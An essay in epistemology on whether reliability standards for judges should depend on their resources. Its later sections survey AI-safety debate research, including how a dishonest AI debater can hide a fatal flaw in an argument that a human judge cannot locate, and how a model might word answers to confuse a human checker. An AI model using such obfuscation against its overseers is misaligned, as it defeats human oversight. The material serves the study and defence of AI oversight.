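The Goldberg Rule also makes it hard to say which methods are available. A clinician who was right 67% of the time was as good as any in the comparison, so she would have met the maximising version of the standard before anyone found the rule. Afterwards she fails it, although she judges as she did before. If we say the rule was always available, because anybody with the data could have worked it out, then nobody knows what the maximum is, since there may be a better formula that no one has found yet. Bishop and Trout are content to compare the rule with known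 alternatives. They note that we can often tell which of two methods is more reliable without knowing exactly how reliable either is, which gives a relative standard a practical advantage over a fixed one. An employer can find out which of two reviewers is better by giving them the same sample of answers, even if the sample is easier than next month's work. To apply a fixed standard of 95%, he has to estimate how each will do on next month's work.

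A judge who uses her resources well may not give every verdict as reliably as she could. Bishop and Trout weigh a method's reliability against the time it takes, and admit that both are rough substitutes for what really matters. Their example is someone deciding whether prisoners are likely to commit another violent crime if released. She would form more true beliefs by counting the people in the room every ten seconds, but she should work on the parole decisions. Metapsychology's review of *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* draws the further lesson that a less reliable method is sometimes preferable because it leaves resources for other things.

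Suppose a reviewer has five hours to check 60 answers. If she spends 15 minutes on each answer she checks, her verdicts are right 95% of the time, but she gets through only 20. She has to approve the other 40 unread, and 80% of those are correct. She can expect 19 right verdicts from the answers she checks and 32 from the rest, or 51 in total. If she instead spends five minutes on each answer, her verdicts are right 88% of the time, but she can check all 60 and expect about 53 right verdicts. The second approach is a better use of her five hours, even though each verdict is less reliable than she could have made it by spending longer on that answer.

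The philosopher Ram Neta objects that considerations like these are practical, and that a purely epistemic evaluation should depend only on reliability. Bishop and Trout reply that psychologists who study good reasoning recommend easier methods over harder ones when other things are equal, and that advice no human can follow is useless. This is a good reply if the question is which method to advise, but a weaker one if the question is which verdicts to accept. The employer can advise his reviewer to use the five-minute method and still decide that its verdict isn't good enough for a clause that limits the firm's liability.

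### Two judges

Suppose two judges mark the same answers correct or incorrect. Judge A is right 60% of the time, which is the best she can do. Judge B is right 90% of the time but could be right 95% of the time. Under the maximising version, A passes and B fails.

An employer who followed this standard would act on A's marks and disregard B's. If the judges' errors are independent and each judge is equally reliable whether she marks an answer correct or incorrect, B will be right and A wrong on 36% of the answers (0.90 × 0.40), and A will be right and B wrong on 6% (0.60 × 0.10). They will therefore disagree on 42% of the answers, and in six out of seven of those disagreements the employer would act on the wrong mark.

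A defender of resource-relative standards might try to change the function. Here are some possibilities, with an absolute standard of 0.80 for comparison.

| Standard | Required of A | A at 0.60 | Required of B | B at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, 0.80 | 0.80 | fails | 0.80 | passes |
| Best available | 0.60 | passes | 0.95 | fails |
| Nine-tenths of the best available | 0.54 | passes | 0.855 | passes |
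| Best available, but at least 0.80 | 0.80 | fails | 0.95 | fails |
| Best available, but at least 0.80 and at most 0.90 | 0.80 | fails | 0.90 | passes |

If the standard is nine-tenths of the best available reliability, B passes, but so does A. The problem also returns if B's reliability falls to 0.85, because she would then fail while A could pass with 0.54. A minimum like Alston's would exclude A but would not help B. Under the attainment version, B's result depends on the comparison group. She passes if judges with her resources commonly reach 0.88 and fails if they commonly reach 0.92.

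No choice of function avoids the problem altogether. If a standard requires more of B than of A, A could pass just above her required ratio while B fails just below hers, even though B is more reliable. Only an absolute standard, which requires the same of every judge, rules this out for every pair. The defender can still limit the damage. In the last row of the table, no judge passes with less than 0.80 and no judge fails with 0.90 or more, so a judge who fails is never more than ten percentage points better than one who passes. If the employer narrows this band, the judge's resources matter less.

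Another defence is to look more closely at B's resources. If she could reach 0.95 only by spending three times as long on each answer, then 0.90 may be her true maximum in the time she has. Counting time as a resource is reasonable, because the employer can see and control it. But B might also fall short because she is tired, bored or careless. If the defender counts her concentration as a resource too, then every judge would pass, because any mistake could be put down to a lack of concentration. The maximising version therefore needs to distinguish the resources a judge has from how well she uses them, which is hard to do for things like attention.

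The defender could also take failing B to mean only that her verdict is not final yet, because she can still improve it, while A can do no better. The maximising version makes more sense this way, as a rule for when to stop checking. The employer sends B's work back and gets 0.95. But if the deadline has passed, or B has left the firm, he has to choose between the verdicts he already has, and B's is much better. The fact that A has finished also does not show that 0.60 is enough for the employer's purposes.

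### When the best available method is usually wrong

Neither of Goldman's resource-relative versions has a lower limit on reliability. If the best anyone can do is to be right 30% of the time, someone who is right 30% of the time meets the standard.

Dusi finds the same weakness in Gigerenzer's notion of "ecological rationality", which counts a method as rational in an environment, relative to another method, if it does better there. A method with a truth ratio of 0.30 would then be rational relative to one at 0.20, but Dusi thinks nobody would call it rational. He recommends a condition similar in form to Alston's, under which a method must both beat its rival and exceed a minimum well above one half. He believes that Gigerenzer's school already assumes such a minimum, because it has never proposed a rule of thumb with an average accuracy below 0.50, and probably none below 0.60 or 0.70.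 This is rather weak evidence, because researchers have little reason to publish rules that mostly fail, and a coin toss already averages 0.50 in a choice between two companies.

For questions with two possible answers, the difficulty is easy to avoid. If a judge is right only 30% of the time about whether answers are correct, the employer can do the opposite of what she recommends and be right 70% of the time. As long as he knows her record, he can be right at least half the time by choosing whether to follow her recommendations or do the opposite.

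Reversing the judge's verdict no longer works when there are more than two options. Suppose a machine has broken down, any one of ten parts could be to blame, and the judge names the right part 30% of the time. She clearly knows something, since guessing would be right 10% of the time, but reversing her verdict tells us only that some other part is at fault. If nobody with her resources could do better, her verdict is acceptable under both of Goldman's versions. Neither version can rank giving no verdict above giving hers, because a judge who gives no verdicts has no truth ratio to compare with anyone else's. Under a minimum standard, the employer can conclude that no available verdict is good enough.

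A minimum above one half is sensible for acceptance, because it would be strange to settle a question in favour of a claim that is more likely to be false than true. A verdict that falls below the minimum can still be useful. A mechanic who has to test the ten parts one at a time should start with the one the judge named. He would treat the verdict only as a working assumption, and would not order a replacement until the test had shown that the part was broken.

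## Appraising the judge and relying on the judgement

If nobody in her position could name the faulty part more than 30% of the time, the mechanic may be right not to order a replacement on the judge's word, but it seems unfair to say that she has failed. The main argument for a resource-relative standard develops this thought:

1. A judge ought to meet a standard only if she can.
2. Judges with limited resources cannot meet a high fixed standard.
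3. So the standard for these judges must fall to a level that they can meet.

Ethics has a familiar principle that "ought" implies "can". *Resource Bounded Agents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Beth, who is standing near Abe while he is pinned to the ground by a ten-ton truck. She may have a duty to call for help, but not to lift the truck. The philosopher Paul Thagard similarly thought that rules for reasoning should not demand more than human psychology generally allows. Alston reports that Goldman, in 1986, described a justified belief as one to which the thinker has "an epistemic right or entitlement", which encouraged the comparison with ethics. If justification is about what people may and may not believe, it seems harsh to fault someone for failing to do the impossible.

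### Impossible standards and high ones

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak showed how quickly a reasonable-sounding standard becomes impossible to meet. People should presumably avoid inconsistent beliefs, since at least one belief in an inconsistent set is false. Suppose someone's beliefs involve 140 logically independent claims. The brute-force way to check whether her beliefs are consistent, meaning that they could all be true together, is to try every combination of truth and falsehood for those claims. Each claim doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2¹⁴⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴². An ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to try them all.

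The encyclopedia calls this the number of pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs, which someone could check in 27 hours at ten seconds each. Checking pairs would miss some conflicts, because three or more beliefs can be inconsistent even when every pair is fine. For example, a contract might say that the supplier will deliver no earlier than 1 June, that the buyer will pay at least 30 days after delivery, and that the buyer will pay by 15 June. Any two of these terms could hold together, but not all three.

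Cherniak concluded that a rational person need only remove some of her inconsistencies some of the time, because she often has better things to do. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah doubted that such weak conditions could tell us what it takes to be an agent. As the encyclopedia points out, someone who removed a few inconsistencies only on Tuesdays would meet these conditions. Cherniak also had a stricter theory of "feasible inferences", which requires more of people when they can easily retrieve the relevant information from memory.

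His example rules out demanding perfect consistency, but a truth ratio of 95% is well short of perfection. Even the legal reviewer could reach 99% by accepting only textbook answers, though she would then reject most of the correct ones. Limited resources reduce the number of questions a judge can settle at a given reliability, sometimes to zero. They make a fixed standard impossible to meet only if it also requires her to settle a minimum share of the questions. Otherwise she can meet it by giving no verdict when she isn't reliable enough. If she can't tell when that is, her employer can still decline to act on her marks.

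Hughes, in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, makes suspended judgement central to a theory of how limited people should think. He argues that someone should have a belief about a question if she can form one reliably, and should otherwise suspend judgement. He compares himself with SuperMind, an imaginary thinker with unlimited computing power. SuperMind should believe a very difficult theorem because she can easily prove it, while Hughes should suspend judgement because he could only guess. Given complicated evidence about the weather in Paris, SuperMind should believe that the chance of rain is exactly 0.67745. Hughes can reliably judge only that it is between 0.5 and 0.8, so he should believe that. A limited judge can often meet a fixed standard in the same way, by giving a vaguer verdict. The reviewer may be unable to tell whether a court would enforce a clause, but still be good at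 spotting clauses unusual enough to send to a lawyer.

Hughes leaves open how reliable a way of forming beliefs must be, but nothing in his theory lowers the threshold for weaker thinkers. He accepts that nobody has to form a belief if she could not easily form a reliable one. His imagined friend Morris believes that two things are both true, but cannot reliably work out from this that one of them is true. Hughes thinks Morris is rational to suspend judgement about it, like someone with poor eyesight who won't guess how many fingers the optician is holding up. But Hughes denies that an unreliable belief is rational just because someone cannot get rid of it. If someone's brain makes her favour evidence for what she already believes, he calls the resulting beliefs irrational.

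That denial is easier to defend for acceptance than for belief, because acceptance is voluntary. A reviewer who can't help believing confident-sounding answers can still mark them "unsure" once she knows about her weakness.

### What a judge can do

A standard can be legitimate even for people who cannot meet it. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that a person's evidence can support a belief that she is psychologically unable to form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who can't properly assess the evidence that her son has committed a crime. Many people would say that she ought to believe he is guilty. Feldman and Conee also mentioned teachers whose standard for an A is beyond most of their students. This example is weaker, according to the encyclopedia, because a standard that no student could meet would be unreasonable.

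Still, grading is similar to the employer's case. A truth ratio of 95% may be beyond his reviewer but within reach of an experienced lawyer, and the reviewer's limits don't entitle her to a pass any more than a student's limits entitle him to an A. A pass mark is a condition for having a certain status, and someone can fail to meet it without violating a duty. A student who gets a B hasn't violated any duty, whereas Beth, if she had a duty to lift the truck, would be violating it by standing there.

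The word "can" is also ambiguous. The philosopher David Lewis observed that he could speak Finnish in the sense that, unlike an ape, he had the right kind of larynx and nervous system. But he couldn't hold a conversation in it, because he had never learned it. Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, applies a standard theory from linguistics, on which a person ought to do the best thing possible given certain fixed circumstances. If Kerry's library books are due at six, she ought to return them by six. Given that it is 5.40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because only the second takes her distance from the library as fixed.

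Carr uses this theory to defend ideal norms, such as complete consistency, that no human can satisfy. Ideal norms take none of our cognitive limits as fixed, while everyday norms of reasoning take some as fixed. Someone who forgets part of her evidence falls short of the ideal, but given that she has forgotten it, she ought to believe what the rest supports. If Carr is right, the argument for resource-relativity leaves the higher standard in place and shows only that there is also a lower one, which applies once we take the judge's limits as fixed.

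It is hard to say which limits those are. Carr observes that philosophers usually make allowance for limited computing power, storage and processing speed, but not for implicit bias, delusions or overrating one's own driving. She finds no sharp, principled line between the two groups, since both kinds of limit are widespread and people can reduce both, for example by practising logic or watching for their biases. She concludes that the line depends on convention or context, and notes that people sometimes call a belief rational given the believer's delusion.

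Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, proposes allowing for a person's cognitive architecture, the features of her mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. This includes the capacity of her working memory but not its current contents. Delusional reasoning and bad rules of thumb are processes that run on the architecture, and she could have used better ones. Thorstad also recognises limits that come from her surroundings. On this proposal, we should presumably allow for a reviewer's working memory and her five-minute deadline, but not for her having forgotten a legal rule.

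Hughes rejects the division because a limit of either kind can lead to a guess or to suspended judgement. Someone who lacks the computing power to solve a problem is irrational if she guesses the answer, but rational if she suspends judgement because she knows she is biased. His own view also has a boundary problem. A taxi driver on a busy roundabout need not work out 9 × 12, although he could easily do it if he pulled over. Someone with overwhelming evidence that her friend is a murderer should believe it, although she can't while she believes only what she wants to believe. Hughes admits that he doesn't know why the driver's excuse is good and hers is bad.

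### Doing one's best and being right often enough

Suppose we settle all these disputes in the judge's favour and agree that she did everything anyone could ask of her. That would clear her of fault, but it wouldn't show that her employer may act on her verdict. Appraising a judge means assessing how well she did with what she had, whereas relying on her judgement means staking something on its being correct. In the first batch of answers, 60 of the 780 that the reviewer accepted were wrong, and each of those mistakes harms her employer just as much no matter how hard she tried.

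Thorstad thinks that human limits matter a great deal to rationality, but in The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds* he says that he blames "attitudes rather than agents". In his view, rational people often use quick methods because better ones require too many resources or exceed their abilities, but the beliefs they end up with can still be irrational. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the study of bounded rationality, was more generous and called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. If we extend Simon's standard to verdicts, the reviewer's marks could all be rational, but the employer would still not know how many of them were correct.

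In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, part of a discussion of Thorstad's book, Alexandra Peláez distinguishes whether an inquiry is wise from whether it is conducted well. Someone may be wasting her time investigating a conspiracy theory, yet do it well by using reliable sources and weighing the counterevidence. Conversely, a five-minute check of a contract can be a sensible use of time but a poor check. Thorstad does not himself hold that an inquiry can be good or bad simply as an inquiry, but he replies that the idea is compatible with his account of when inquiry is rational.

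Goldman himself later distinguished blamelessness from reliability. In *Strong and Weak Justification* (1988), he imagined someone in a pre-scientific culture who makes a prediction by a method that his culture approves, such as astrology. People are inclined to call the prediction unjustified, because the method is no good, but also justified, because he had no way of knowing better. Goldman concluded that "justified" has two senses. According to G. J. Mattey's lecture notes on the paper, a strongly justified belief comes from a reliable method that the believer acquired in a suitable way and has no reason to distrust. The philosopher Ernest Sosa summarises a weakly justified belief as "blameless though ill-formed". A belief from an unreliable method is weakly justified if the believer does not think the method is unreliable, has no reliable way of telling that it is, and trusts no other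 process that would have led him to think so.

Perhaps the astrologer could have counted his failures, but Goldman answered that the astrological establishment might explain them away by methods the astrologer was in no position to expose. Goldman also conceded that "available" evidence is a vague notion, since availability depends on how hard the evidence is to get. Weak justification is therefore relative to resources. If the astrologer were given a book on statistics, he might lose his weak justification, although his predictions would be no worse. The reliability needed for strong justification would stay the same.

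A neighbour deciding when to plant his crops would need a strongly justified prediction, or something close to it. But reliance does not always require strong justification. A reviewer who has wrongly convinced herself that her method is useless lacks strong justification for her marks, but her employer can rely on them if he knows that they are nearly always correct.

Blame still has some bearing on reliance. If a reviewer made her mistakes through carelessness, closer supervision may improve her work, and her employer has reason to worry that her next batch will be worse. If she did her best, he needs a better tool or a different reviewer. But this only helps him predict or improve her reliability, and he still has to decide how much reliability is enough.

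### What the inquirer needs

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig asks what people gain from having the concept of knowledge. They need true beliefs about their surroundings, and other people are often better placed to find things out, as someone up a tree is better placed to see an approaching tiger. So they need a way to pick out good informants, and Craig argues that the concept of knowledge grew out of this need. A good informant is someone whom the inquirer can reach and recognise as reliable, and who is as likely to be right as the inquirer's purposes require.

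The required reliability thus depends on what the inquirer wants the information for. The legal reviewer, with a truth ratio of 92.3%, may be a good informant for an employer who wants a rough summary of a contract and a bad one for an employer who is about to sign it. Each employer would require the same reliability from an experienced lawyer as from a language model, so the standard is absolute, though it varies with the stakes. Craig adds that people recommend informants to others whose needs they don't know, which favours a concept of knowledge strict enough to suit inquirers with a lot to lose. Similarly, an employer who keeps the reviewer's marks to himself can set the required reliability by his own needs, but if he passes them on to clients, he should allow for the most cautious of them.

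Carr draws on a related view, defended by Sinan Dogramaci and others, that people call one another rational or irrational to encourage ways of reasoning that make testimony trustworthy. Carr thinks this would explain why people make no special allowance for a conspiracy theorist who can't reason any better, even though moral obligations do vary with ability. (Jeff Bezos may be obliged to give away billions that other people don't have.) If the standard of rationality varied with each speaker's psychology, listeners would have to study that psychology before they knew how far to trust her.

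Craig's requirement that the inquirer can recognise a good informant also helps with a puzzle about exceptional ability. Carr takes from Dogramaci the example of a man who looks at the basic axioms of arithmetic and immediately infers that every natural number is the sum of four square numbers. The theorem does follow from the axioms, but most people would call his leap irrational, because it looks like a lucky guess. Hughes thinks that if someone could make such leaps reliably, she would be rational to make them. He compares her to a person who can see a rabbit two miles away, though nobody around her believes she can.

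Both reactions make sense if the man is deciding what to believe and others are deciding whether to trust him. He may be entitled to believe the theorem. But people who have never checked his record can't tell him from a guesser, so they shouldn't take his word yet. In this case the judge deserves a good appraisal, but other people still have reason not to rely on him.

### When no judge is good enough

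A defender of resource-relative standards can also appeal to the inquirer's needs. For example, a farmer with a sick cow may live several days from the nearest vet. He has to decide whether to treat the cow now, and the only person he can ask is a neighbour who is right about such cases 60% of the time. Telling him that only people who are right 90% of the time are good informants does not help him decide. The defender may add that a standard nobody can meet gives no guidance about what to do, because it rules out every source.

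Carr answers a similar complaint about ideal norms by pointing to a library's rules. Borrowers must return their books on time, pay a fine if they don't, and answer calls from the collections agency if they don't pay the fine. Someone with an overdue book has already broken a rule, but the library still has instructions for her. The employer could write his rules the same way. He would act directly on the marks of any reviewer with a truth ratio of at least 95%. If no reviewer reached that ratio, he would have a lawyer recheck the most important clauses, and if he had no lawyer, he would use the answers only in drafts.

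Carr argues that the second-best option may not be the one that most resembles the best, so back-up rules like these need not tell people to get as close as possible to the original standard. A reviewer who can't reach 95% might do more good by passing difficult clauses on to a lawyer than by working to raise her truth ratio from 88% to 90%.

The farmer can't put off his decision, so if he has no better way to choose, he should probably follow his neighbour's advice. He settles for 60% reliability because he has no better source, and the reason the neighbour isn't more reliable doesn't matter to him. If a more reliable neighbour turned up, he should follow her advice instead, even if she was less careful than the first, just as the employer should prefer judge B's marks to judge A's. How much reliability the farmer should settle for depends on his own options, and the neighbours' resources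 matter only through their effect on reliability.

In epistemologists' examples, people usually judge for themselves. The judge's resources then determine both how reliable her judgement is and whether she has anything better to go on, so it is easy to confuse the inquirer's options with the judge's resources. When one person judges and another decides, the judge's resources and the decider's options can change separately. If the employer finds a lawyer willing to check the contracts, the reviewer still has the same five minutes and lack of training, but the employer no longer has any reason to settle for her verdict.

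## Fixed reliability from a judge with limited resources

If the reviewer isn't reliable enough on her own, her employer can get her some help. Suppose he hires two lawyers to advise her, and they disagree about whether a court would enforce a clause. She now has to decide which of them to believe, although she doesn't know the law herself. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman asked what a novice can go on in this position, and he allowed her five kinds of evidence:

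- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- what other experts think about the question
- what people who can assess expertise think of the two, including any qualifications they have awarded them
- signs of bias, or of an interest in the answer
- how often each expert has been right in the past.

All of these can mislead her. She can't check most of the lawyers' premises, so she may have to go by who seems to have the better replies, and a lawyer can seem to win an argument just by being quick and confident. If ten other lawyers support one side but would have repeated whatever their old professor told them, their support adds no evidence beyond the professor's opinion. Past record is more useful than it first appears, because some expert claims become easy to check later. For example, a novice who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still check an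 expert's prediction by looking at the sky on that day.

Goldman's conclusion was mixed, and he gave no figure for how reliable a novice can become. Computer scientists can sometimes give such a figure, because they choose the rules of the conversation between the expert and the novice.

### Checking what one cannot see

A colour-blind judge holds two balls that look the same to her, and a witness with normal sight claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him again and asks whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and will be right half the time. If she accepts his claim only after ten correct answers in a row, the probability that she accepts a false claim is 1 in 1,024, even though she still can't see any difference between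 the balls.

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. The judge, or verifier, has limited computing power, while the prover may have any amount and may lie. By convention, the judge must accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 when the prover is honest (completeness), and must have at most a 1/3 probability of accepting a false claim, whatever the prover does (soundness). These limit the same two rates as the legal reviewer's *t* and *f*, but they apply to every claim rather than to the average over a batch.

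She can then make errors as rare as she likes by repeating the exchange with new coin tosses and taking the majority outcome. If she is right two-thirds of the time in each run, 101 runs bring her error rate below 1 in 1,000. Her limited time restricts which claims she can check, but it does not change the required reliability. So a judge with limited resources can meet an absolute standard for a very large class of claims. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that this class includes all of PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

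The truth ratio of the claims she accepts still depends on the base rate. If only 1% of the claims that reach her are true, accepting 2/3 of the true ones and 1/3 of the false ones only doubles the odds, so about 2% of the accepted claims are true. If she repeats the exchange until both error rates fall to 0.1%, the figure rises to 91%. An employer who wants a fixed truth ratio can therefore get it if he knows roughly how common true claims are and has her repeat the exchange enough times.

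The theory assumes that the verifier carries out each check perfectly and that claims have a precise mathematical definition. The claim "a court would enforce this clause" has no such definition, because somebody has to judge whether it is true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem fails once the computation has to consult a black box such as human judgement. They recover a similar result using two competing provers.

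### More judges

Repetition can also help judges who give opinions instead of running checks. Suppose each judge answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Three judges are all right 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

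Now suppose that 30% of the questions mislead every judge in the same way. To be right 60% of the time overall, each judge must be right on six-sevenths of the other questions.

| Number of votes | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, 30% of questions mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 69.7% |
| 101 | about 98% | 70% |

No number of votes can take the second panel past 70%. A small trial might not reveal the problem, since with three votes the second panel does slightly better than the first. Agreement among the judges does not help the employer spot it either, because they agree unanimously on exactly the questions that mislead them all. The same thing can happen if he asks one language model the same question 101 times, or if the judges share a mistaken assumption with the system they are checking.

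The colour-blind judge avoids this by tossing a new coin in each round, which makes a lying witness's errors independent of one another. Judges who give opinions can't make their own errors independent in this way. The employer can choose people with different training, but he can't be sure that they will make different mistakes.

### Two debaters and a judge

The first kind of evidence on Goldman's list was the experts' arguments. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to make these more useful to a weak judge. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Each system tries to win but chooses its own answer, so both may give the same one. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is right, training the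 systems to win should also make them honest.

Debates can be short because they cover only the point in dispute. In one of their examples, the debaters argue about how many prime numbers there are in some range. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them, but she can test whether a single number is prime. She asks Alice how many there are in each half of the range. Alice's two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and they repeat the process for about 20 rounds, until they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice had given the right total, Bob would have had no wrong figure to point to.

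Irving and colleagues prove that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. Without a debate, a judge who checks a proposed answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The theorem does not account for errors by the judge, because she is an algorithm that always gives the correct output. It also assumes that the debaters can do any amount of computation. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

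They do infer from it that there is "some threshold of judge performance" beyond which only the debaters' abilities limit debate in practice. This would be an absolute standard, but they don't know how high the threshold is or whether people reach it. One worry is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's rebuttal may rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

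Some of their remedies would raise the judge's performance, such as training her or taking a majority vote of several judges. A vote won't help against a falsehood that most people believe. Another remedy is to find out which questions people judge badly and not rely on debate for those. Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance fine but say successful lies "could be disastrous". *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) similarly asks judges for probabilities, so that a judge can report low confidence when she learns nothing useful from the debate. Like suspending judgement, this works only if she recognises when she is confused, and a good liar will try to make her feel certain.

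### An error that nobody can find

A debate can go wrong even if the judge makes no mistakes. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that they tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. To support this, she says it has no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob can run a standard test that quickly shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal any factors, and finding them could take longer than anyone can wait. So he knows that Alice is wrong about at least one half, but he doesn't know which. If the rules require him to say where her argument fails, he has to guess each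 time the range is divided. The judge will probably end up checking a small range that has no factors in it, and will correctly find that Alice was right about that range. This can't happen in the PSPACE theorem, because Bob has unlimited computing power and would find the factors.

The judge can't avoid the problem by distrusting every argument in which Bob finds no error, because Bob finds no error in an honest argument either.

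Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring more of Alice. In the simplest version, she writes out her whole chain of reasoning in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. An honest debater can win with polynomial computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so a person might check a few sentences of a contract that would take days to read. The drawback is that someone must be able to write the complete argument, so Alice can't defend a conclusion she reached by reasoning that no person could follow even with plenty of time.

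Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as an "oracle", a source of answers that both debaters can predict. In the simple version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and the correct conclusion is whatever follows from its answers. The protocol then never errs, but only because a wrong human judgement can't occur in the model. If everyone would misread a clause in the same way, that misreading counts as correct.

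A second version allows people to disagree. In the paper's example, one system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. It must also estimate how likely a person is to see the flaw, say 3/4. If its opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the first system wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. The protocol accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5. This is the same reliability as the earlier 60% judge, but here a majority of 101 runs would be right about 98% of the time, because the theorem makes each rater's answer an independent draw.

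This version also assumes that small changes in the raters' probabilities make only a small difference to the conclusion. If every probability changes by at most 0.01, the chance of a "yes" at the end must change by less than 0.01*K* for some number *K*. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. Even with *K* = 1, however, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The authors presumably chose these constants to make the proof easy, and their computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones.

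So the theorem covers variation among raters but not their errors. If three-quarters of them see a flaw that isn't there, the first system still has to predict 3/4. The paper's open problems include whether debate could still work when the oracle answers some of the questions incorrectly.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with hidden errors without making Alice write everything out. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, not find the false one. Alice then has to pick a claim for which his estimate is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way. If neither of them can locate a mistake, Bob wins.

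Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and nobody can tell which. Bob can give each step a probability of 99%. Alice cannot show that any of these estimates is unreasonable, and together they allow a high probability that her conclusion is false. The paper proves that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does.

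But an honest Alice may also lose if her argument needs all 100 steps, because small risks add up, as in the contract that depended on a hundred answers. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities of their parts. The paper compares a stable argument to a set of software tests. Bob may doubt whether any single test shows that a program works, but a large set of tests can still make it likely. An honest Alice whose only arguments are unstable will lose, so the protocol gives up some true conclusions to keep out false ones.

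An employer who mainly fears wrong answers might accept that trade, but he still has to trust the judge at the end of the debate, because this theorem also uses human judgement as the ground truth and does not allow for mistakes in it. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the people who wrote the current version, dated July 2026, found and fixed the error.

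### Slips in the checking

People make mistakes even in simple checks. If the colour-blind judge misremembers one time in ten whether she swapped the balls, an honest witness will seem to give ten right answers in a row only 35% of the time. She can allow for this by accepting the witness if at least eight of the ten answers seem right. An honest witness then passes 93% of the time and a lying one 5.5%.

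Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, build such slips into the theory. A person questions a single language model about a fixed claim, and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when she does it properly, and *c* the lowest probability that she does do it properly. In the worst case, every check she botches counts as a pass, so the probability that a false claim passes is at most

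1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

She multiplies these bounds for all the checks so far and accepts the claim once the product is no higher than the false-acceptance rate she will tolerate.

In their main example, a language model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser picks requirements at random, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap, and compares the times. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, a properly executed check misses the conflict 99% of the time. If she does each check properly 90% of the time, the bound is 0.991 per check, and she needs 332 passes to get below 5%. The authors imagine a budget of 20 checks, so she can't meet the standard. (If she had time for 200 checks, she would do better to go through the whole list twice, which would miss the conflict at most 1% of the time.)

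Under these conditions, the theorem gives only a very weak guarantee that a correct schedule will be accepted. The guaranteed probability of acceptance is the probability that the model answers every question adequately and the organiser does every check properly. For 332 checks, the probability that she does them all properly is less than one in a trillion. She could tolerate some failed checks, as the colour-blind judge does, but that helps much less here. If a botched check reverses the result, a correct schedule fails 10% of her checks and one with a single conflict fails 10.8%, so the two are hard to tell apart. A careless judge can keep her false-acceptance rate below a fixed limit, but she may have to reject nearly everything to do so.

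Splitting a task into smaller checks can help if the small checks are much easier. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to verify the product of two large tables of numbers with the same total effort. The first is to redo the whole multiplication. The second is to run a quick random test five times, where a wrong product passes each test at most half the time. If at most 5% of wrong products may be accepted, the five tests meet the limit with an upper bound of 3.3%, while the full calculation misses it with a bound of 6.2%. The five tests are guaranteed to accept at least 91.1% of correct products, slightly less than the 93.8% for the full calculation. But these results depend on assumptions about how hard each method is for a person. If the full calculation is half as hard as assumed, it meets the 5% limit too.

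Their theorem requires *c* to hold at every point in the conversation, including when the judge is tired and when the model words an accurate answer so as to confuse her, though her mistakes need not be independent. A reviewer who has done 90% of her past checks properly may fall well below 90% under those conditions, so her average record can't be used as the value of *c*. The authors have not tested whether people can meet this requirement.

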